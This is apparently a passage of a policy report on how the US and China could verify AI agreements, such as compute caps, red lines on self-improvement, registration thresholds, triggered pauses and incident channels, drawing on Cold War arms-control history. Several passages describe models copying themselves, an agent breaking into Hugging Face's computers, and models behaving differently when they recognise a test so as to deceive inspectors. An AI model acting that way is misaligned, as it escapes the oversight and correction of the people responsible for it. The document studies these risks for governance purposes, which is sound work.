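To check a compute cap, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips a country has, where they are, how much power the data centres draw and what the chips are computing. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI describes this in the most detail. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory until they were installed.

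The agreement's technical body could monitor the declared sites with resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could repeat a computation to check that the operator had described it truthfully. It could also restrict the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so chips joined by slow cables could serve users but not train a large model. If the technical body could not tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

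A lower cap requires more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether one with 1,000 could be found, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. The table below combines these judgements with the working speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip assumed earlier.

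| Size of hidden cluster (H100s) | Could others find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very likely | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 320 years |

Someone with a hundred hidden chips could break the MIRI ceiling in four months. Breaking Aguirre's ceiling in the same time would take a site that satellites could see, with electricity use that would stand out. Better algorithms would not change these times, but each year they would let the same hundred chips produce a more dangerous model.

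But finding a large data centre does not reveal what it is computing. Companies already operate lawful sites with more than 100,000 chips, and any of these could exceed Aguirre's ceiling without looking different from outside. He wants the chips to report how much computing they do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that a capable state could not secretly defeat. Until then, even a high cap would need people or trusted instruments on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical inspections can often replace them.

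Developers could also divide a training run among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that progress in this kind of training makes inspections for hidden clusters less reliable. Whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could still expose such a project. The study also suggests checking the building plans of data centres for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with the designs of nuclear plants.

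### What a cap's inspectors would learn besides compliance

A register of chips could also be used as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that governments could more easily disable chips gathered in known places. As a last resort, their draft would allow a country to use sabotage or military force against a project to build superintelligence. China's military would therefore have reason to worry about giving Washington the address of every large data centre. The draft also allows for chips that inspectors could switch off remotely, and these would confirm Beijing's fears about back doors.

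Inspections can also reveal weakness. In the early 1930s the British government resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have shown what the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. China could also want to hide how few chips it has or how poorly some of them perform.

The United States would worry more about exposing its companies' methods. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body all of its training code and data. Although inspectors could not take away storage devices, they could remember a useful method. At the usual rate of progress, a method that cuts training compute by two-thirds is equivalent to about a year's research.

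A neutral inspectorate that tells governments only whether a country is complying could reduce these risks. Coe and Vaynman think it could avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted the inspectors. The IAEA, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, has to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns. The MIRI draft gives up much of this protection, because its technical body would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect neither country to rely on anyone else's analysis. They would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive military sites, but those are the sites a rival would suspect most.

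For suspected hidden sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which would protect secrets but lower the chance of detecting a hidden site.

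### What inspectors would need to see under a red line

A red line on self-improvement concerns what happens inside a laboratory. An outside observer can't tell from its electricity use whether a person approved the latest change to a model.

| What inspectors need | What it would show | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Models, including unreleased ones | Whether a system can copy or improve itself | The company's most valuable product, in a form a thief could copy |
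| Test results | How close a model is to a red line | Its skill at cyberattacks and its own weaknesses |
| Training records | Who approved each change | Methods for training better models with less compute |
| Logs of internal use | Whether AI is doing research without supervision | Research plans and any military work |

Inspectors checking a cap could in principle measure the size of a computation without seeing its content, though the MIRI draft would require more. To check a ban on self-improvement, they would have to see the content. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. They thought this difficulty tolerable in August 2025 because the models of the time did not clearly seem able to advance such research very much. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic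 report that AI does a substantial part of their research.

Checking approvals might be simple if the records were complete. Suppose a laboratory's log lists 2,800 changes to a model, and one in twenty had no genuine approval. An auditor who could recognise a false approval and examined 60 changes at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one violation. But the laboratory could run an unsupervised project on other chips and leave it out of the log. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know where the country's chips were and what they were computing. A strict ban on self-improvement would therefore need much of the inspection that a cap needs, as well as access to models and records.

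A ban also leaves less room for error. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero nuclear weapons would need closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred, because a few secret weapons matter far more when the other side has none. Similarly, a country with a hidden system that improved itself could have a very large advantage over one that had given up such research, while exceeding a compute ceiling by 10% would bring a much smaller advantage. By the same reasoning, a very low cap needs closer monitoring than a high one.

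The part of the MIRI draft that restricts AI research comes closest to a detailed plan for inspecting a red line. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could watch a group of that size. The drafters acknowledge that it would be harder to detect a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers.

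Some red lines would be easier to check. American testers can already download China's open-weight models and measure how well the models copy themselves, and Chinese testers can do the same with American open-weight models, as the Fudan researchers did with Meta's. Most of the strongest American models are closed, so outside testers can at most use them and can't get the weights. If an agent breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. A rule against such break-ins would need fewer inspectors than a ban on self-improvement, although the victim might not be able to prove whose agent did it.

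### Three treaties from the 1970s

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on Soviet and American missiles and bombers, with inspections in both countries. The Soviet government refused, and American officials privately decided they could not accept the inspections either, as Coe and Vaynman document in an online appendix to their article. Satellites later made a narrower agreement possible because they could photograph silos and missile submarines. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for five years without inspections, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

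The satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit the number. The United States was already putting three warheads on each Minuteman III missile, and the Soviet Union soon developed similar weapons. Both countries added thousands of warheads without exceeding their launcher limits. A limit on chips could have a similar weakness, because inspectors can count the chips, but better algorithms increase what each chip can achieve.

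The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, which travel differently through the rock at different test sites. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought the official estimates were too high. Both governments had said they would respect the limit while the treaty awaited approval, but the US Senate did not approve it.

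In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Two years later the governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty came into force in December 1990, more than sixteen years after they signed it. Governments can therefore agree on a number before they have a reliable way to check it, and may even largely respect it. But the dispute over measurement kept the treaty from becoming binding until 1990, even though nuclear tests, unlike training runs, shake the ground thousands of kilometres away.

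Negotiators could have a similar dispute over compute, because developers can use faster, less precise arithmetic to do more operations on the same chip. To settle this in advance, the MIRI draft would count the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to a red line. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so signing the convention required it to give up little. The Soviet Union also signed, then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and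 killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's government admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Even after the Soviet programme came to light, the United States opposed routine inspections under the convention. It mainly wanted to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

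### Prohibitions with and without inspectors

Governments discussed chemical and biological weapons together in the late 1960s, but then negotiated a separate chemical weapons ban with inspections. They finished the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 1992, twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union insisted for years that inspections be voluntary. In 1984, the US Defense Department supported unrestricted access to government facilities, while the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the military chiefs objected to opening unrelated secret sites to the Soviet Union.

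Inspections were one reason for the delay. Another was that many armed forces considered chemical weapons more useful than biological ones. Still, the comparison suggests that countries can agree quickly on a ban without inspections, while one with inspectors can take decades. This is an important and often overlooked reason why red lines look easy to sign. Inspections may be worth the wait, since countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the 1992 convention and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

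Like the biological convention, the existing understandings on AI do not provide for inspection. When Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, neither had to let a foreign officer into a command centre. The Global Call asks for "verifiable" red lines but does not settle who could examine an unreleased American or Chinese model. Supporters of a compute cap, however, usually describe its inspectors in detail, so people usually end up comparing a cap that has inspectors with a red line that has none.

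The two presidents could also promise, without inspections, that neither country would exceed a very high compute cap. Such an agreement would probably be much easier to sign than the MIRI draft, but it would offer little protection against a secret project. The same is true of an uninspected ban on self-improvement.

Better inspection methods would not be enough on their own. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be seriously open to a deal. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible. Before the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's military strength. That conclusion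 made inspections seem less harmful.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

During the Cold War, governments controlled the missiles and warheads they agreed to limit. Private companies own most of the chips and models that an AI agreement would cover, and they would fear losing secrets to commercial rivals as well as to a foreign state. The United States has opened private businesses to inspection before. In 1998, Congress passed a law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and the government keeps its own resident safety inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants. But an AI company would probably object much more strongly to a Chinese official reading its training code than to an American inspector doing so.

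Software is also much easier to hide than a weapon. Foreign observers who watch a battleship being cut up for scrap know it is gone, but a company that deletes a model may have a copy elsewhere. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, would fit on a portable drive at four bits per weight. The 24 hours' notice in the MIRI draft would leave time to copy a forbidden model and delete the original, though inspectors could search people leaving the site. Moving ten thousand chips in that time would be much harder.

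AI models may also deceive inspectors, which is the danger behind the Beijing red line on deception. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so inspectors might need to examine its weights and training history as well as its answers. Developers would be least willing to give a rival country that kind of access.

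## Proposals that combine numbers with prohibitions

Governments can combine a compute threshold with a capability red line, using the threshold to decide which models developers must test and the red line to decide which results are unacceptable. The red line would still apply to small models that nobody tested in advance. Other designs tie a pause to a particular event or slow down the whole industry.

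### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is harmless, and the European Commission can add smaller models if their abilities or number of users justify it. California and New York chose a threshold ten times higher.

| Law | What it covers | Main duties |
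|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents, prevent theft |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP from developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
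| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public, whatever their compute | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion |

The revenue test is meant to spare smaller companies, according to Lawfare. But in a treaty it would also exempt military laboratories, which sell nothing and so could train models of any size without registering them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that American law require regular risk reports and independent evaluators, in addition to what California and New York require. Under Amodei's version, as BestHub summarises it, models above 10²⁵ FLOP would need outside testing before release if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Governments could then block the release of a model whose abilities were dangerous.

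China's rules apply to AI services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute they use. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. But the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they could miss an agent that only rewrites training code inside a laboratory. China's main AI standards committee is worried about such systems, and wrote in September 2026 that the possibility of AI's evolution exceeding human control "demands attention and vigilance", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. In its new framework, the committee advises developers to check safety during training but does not require it.

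The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP could determine whether both countries have models to register under a treaty. By Epoch AI's estimates, ByteDance's Doubao-pro is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but below the American one of 10²⁶, while xAI's Grok 4 is above both. A joint threshold of 10²⁶ might at first cover only American models, which Washington would be unlikely to accept, whereas 10²⁵ would cover models from both countries. Better algorithms would make either threshold less effective, as they would a cap. But lowering a threshold only adds models to a register, so a government would have less reason to veto that than a lower cap.

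Washington would need a national rule to replace the reporting requirement that Trump revoked, though the largest companies could reuse much of what they prepare for California. Beijing would have to extend its filing system to models that are never released. Both would also have to accept a red line, and the least burdensome useful one is probably a ban on copying models without an authorised operator's approval.

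### Response levels instead of a single line

Liu Chong argued in September 2026 that AI changes too fast for a single clear line between safe and unsafe systems. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Liu proposed that the United States and China build a system that adjusts its response as risks change, instead of defining abstract red lines. The South Korean news agency Newspim reported his proposal from an article in the South China Morning Post.

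Liu nevertheless wants common answers on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. An agreed answer to the last question would serve much the same purpose as a red line, except that a developer who reached that point would have to stop but would not have broken the agreement. That should make developers more willing to report what they find.

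Another CICIR scholar, Li Yan, who heads the institute's work on technology and cybersecurity, is more comfortable with prohibitions. After the September summit, Li suggested that the two countries notify each other of incidents and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. Two senior people at the same think tank differ on this, so neither is a reliable guide to what Beijing would propose.

Responses to self-copying, for example, might have three levels. At the lowest, a model can copy itself when told to, and its developer files the test result. At the next, the model copies itself during a test without being told to, and the developer must isolate it and inform both governments. At the highest, a copy has reached someone else's computers, and training stops until both governments have reviewed the incident.

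Both countries have experience with this kind of grading. China's 2017 emergency plan sorts cybersecurity incidents into four grades, and a 2025 risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI uses yellow lines as warnings before red ones. Several American developers require stronger safeguards when tests show their models have gained dangerous skills.

Assigning the level could be contentious, as it has been with nuclear accidents. Governments rate their own accidents on an international scale from one to seven. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at four, then raised the rating to five within a week and to seven after a month. The scale is meant to inform the public, so Japan broke no commitment by raising its rating late. If a rating of seven had obliged Japan to shut its other reactors, officials would have had a much stronger reason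 to delay.

Liu thinks neither country needs to share its core technology or model parameters, but he wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. That would be Washington's main concession. Beijing would have to admit to incidents at its own companies, and both governments would have to accept a shared definition of when a valuable project must stop.

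### Commitments that wait for a trigger

Governments could also promise to act if a particular capability appears. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes such a scheme for developers. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. They all study the capability and add safeguards, then resume work once the models meet agreed safety conditions.

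A pledge like this seems to require little sacrifice while the trigger is far off. If stopping would mean a loss of 100 for a country, and its officials see a 10% chance of reaching the trigger while the agreement lasts, the expected loss is 10. That figure rises towards 100 as the capability gets closer. Governments would therefore find the pledge easiest to sign while they still consider the danger remote, and would be most tempted to abandon it just before they had to stop.

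The two governments would also have to decide who pauses. American developers are more likely to reach a trigger first. If only the developer that reached it had to stop, Chinese companies could catch up, so Washington would want everyone to stop at once. Beijing would object to that for much the same reason it would object to a freeze on chips, because it would preserve the American lead. Either rule also gives developers a reason not to look too hard for the capability. The IDAIS Venice statement covers part of this problem by calling for national authorities to commit in advance to tripwires and contingency plans, with independent audits of developers' claims.

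In an August 2026 post that suggests how China might choose a trigger, the state broadcaster CCTV called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments define such a threat narrowly, broaden the definition over time, and use it to decide when to slow development. A narrow definition could start with conduct that neither government defends, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

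The same post also argued that before asking China to restrict its models, the United States should investigate its own companies, submit them to outside audits and publish its rules. The Center for American Progress considers this mostly achieved, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits from January 2028. But the Trump administration has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret, so Beijing cannot see whether the rules bind American companies equally.

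Bessent's position is almost the reverse. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this leaves room for an American pause if China also paused, though he may only have wanted to reject the idea. If each government waits for the other, neither will act, and the wait can last decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China both signed it on the day it opened for signature in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

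One government can instead move first and invite the other to match it. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. These steps needed no treaty or inspectors, but American officials later could not confirm that Russia had done everything it promised. Washington could stop one kind of AI experiment for six months and continue the pause only if Beijing paused the same work.

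### Slowing down together

In July 2026 employees of the leading American AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,300 of them eventually signed. The signatories want the option to "buy time", but argue that no company or country can realistically slow down alone. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, according to the text quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The letter does not specify those tools.

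AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly, as influencing when developers in one country, or everywhere, build AI above a specified level of capability. Unlike a red line, which bans building a system, a pacing rule sets when developers may build it. The project's earlier scenario, Plan A, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the project now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better.

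Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needs time to catch up, and that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. After that, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

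Governments could use compute to set the number for such a limit. At the growth rates used earlier, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year and a hundredfold in about 20 months. If governments allowed training compute only to double each year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year and a hundredfold gain would take about 31 months, less than a year longer. If they froze training compute entirely, the same gain would take a little over four years. Automated research could bring it much sooner under either rule.

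The slowdown would also have to cover both countries. If American developers only doubled their training compute each year while Chinese developers continued to increase theirs fivefold, the 20-fold gap between Grok 4 and Doubao-pro would close in a little over three years. Amodei therefore insists that China must not overtake the democracies, and supports strict chip controls to prevent it. Beijing is unlikely to join a slowdown on those terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had warned in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

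China may also see less need to slow down. Kyle Chan argues in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies and officials think runaway self-improvement is a long way off, partly because they have less compute. They are trying to move faster to close the gap. The November article in *Qiushi* may be a sign that this is changing.

Both governments have some experience holding models back. American officials used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. China's filing rules can also delay a release. These measures delay products, while the pacing proposals would also slow research inside laboratories. Amodei's evaluators could work in those laboratories if Beijing and Washington each appointed their own. To reassure the other country, though, each government would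 have to share some of its evaluators' findings.

Some of the pressure for pacing comes from within the United States. A letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, but did not present it as a replacement for government action. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discussed principles for legislation and steps Anthropic would take by itself. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race. A Chinese negotiator could make the same objection about the whole American industry.

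### Starting with incidents and tests

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which Godek and Elmgren wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes a more gradual approach. Officials would develop shared definitions, share information about risks, agree how to notify each other of incidents, and review serious ones afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model this on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

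Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing for ChinaTalk, also recommends starting with easy exchanges of information and moving to technical cooperation later. He asked 13 specialists to rate twelve possible topics. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on Track II dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, AI assistance with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked near the top. The poll is small and drew largely on his own contacts, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with China expect less progress than people who have not.

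Part of this is already under way. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments would share good practice on testing models before release. He also said he expected them to warn each other of serious incidents, but he made no commitment to limit development. Each country would give up little by sharing test methods, because officials could explain how they test for self-copying without revealing how their own models performed. Incident notices are more sensitive. A government might report an experiment that went wrong but would be very unlikely to report an attack it had ordered. Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A workable system would probably begin with accidents.

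### How the designs compare

The table ranks the designs by how soon both governments could plausibly accept them. The ranking is the author's judgement and assumes that each limit comes with enough inspection to check compliance.

| Design, easiest first | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Inspection needed | Nearness to what exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident notices and shared test methods | Low | Low | Almost none | Leaders agreed on a channel and a dialogue |
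| 2. Registration and testing above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a ban on unapproved copying | Low | Low to moderate | Declared figures and test results | Similar duties in some national and state law |
| 3. Graded response levels | Low, then high at the top level | Low, then high at the top level | Incident reports and test results | Fits the dialogue, but no agreed levels |
| 4. Pause triggered by a named capability | None at first, then very high | None at first, then high | Tests of unreleased models, then checks on chips | No agreed trigger |
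| 5. Pure red line: human approval for each self-improvement | Moderate and rising | Moderate and rising | Models, records and chips | Only the principle of human control |
| 6. Coordinated pacing | High | High | Evaluators in laboratories and checks on chips | Bessent has dismissed a pause |
| 7. Pure cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | High almost at once | Low at first, high later | Chips and data centres | Nothing agreed |

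Registration ranks above response levels because officials can apply a number without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. A triggered pause ranks above the pure red line because neither country has to change its research until the trigger is met. Pacing is slightly easier to agree on than the cap because it lets both countries keep improving their models without a final limit. Some of these positions could easily change. If American developers have already passed 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap at 10²⁸ might be easier to agree on than pacing. A ban without inspections on AI that improves itself against orders would rank first, but developers could carry on as before.

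The mixed designs let the two governments agree on definitions, registers and tests first, but they would still have to make the hard choices at the bottom of the table about what to give up. A registration threshold would also give them a common way to count compute, which they would need for a cap.

### When easy steps replace harder ones

Starting with the easy steps could be a mistake if governments then stop there. Kimmel reports that some American critics of China suspect long talks suit Beijing because nothing changes while they continue. He adds that both countries may want talks to look responsible or to delay binding rules. Even modest language can be hard to agree on. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) observes that China is sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals, so the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took real diplomatic work. A government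 that has worked hard for a small agreement may also present it as enough.

This happened with nuclear testing. By the early 1960s, fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections a year to allow for underground ones. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Fallout and public concern then declined, and both countries conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

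To protect the ozone layer, by contrast, countries agreed first on research and then on limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research and exchange information, but did not limit the chemicals responsible. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to freeze and then halve their use of the main ones. The protocol would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined. The first agreement was only part of the reason for the second, because between the two, scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole and chemical companies were developing substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991, after richer countries had created a fund to help pay for the change.

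The test ban removed the harm people could see, while the ozone convention helped reveal how serious ozone loss was. A joint statement on human control of weapons could have the same effect as the test ban, because it addresses a fear voters readily understand and leaves AI research alone. Incident notices are more likely to build pressure for limits, but only if legislators and the public hear about them. If the channel stayed secret, the two governments could use it to manage embarrassing failures and do nothing more. Publishing a yearly count of incidents and setting a date in the first agreement for choosing a registration threshold would make this harder.

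Even a successful sequence could be too slow. American and Chinese officers met under the maritime agreement for sixteen years before their governments adopted non-binding rules of behaviour for ships in 2014. By contrast, OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
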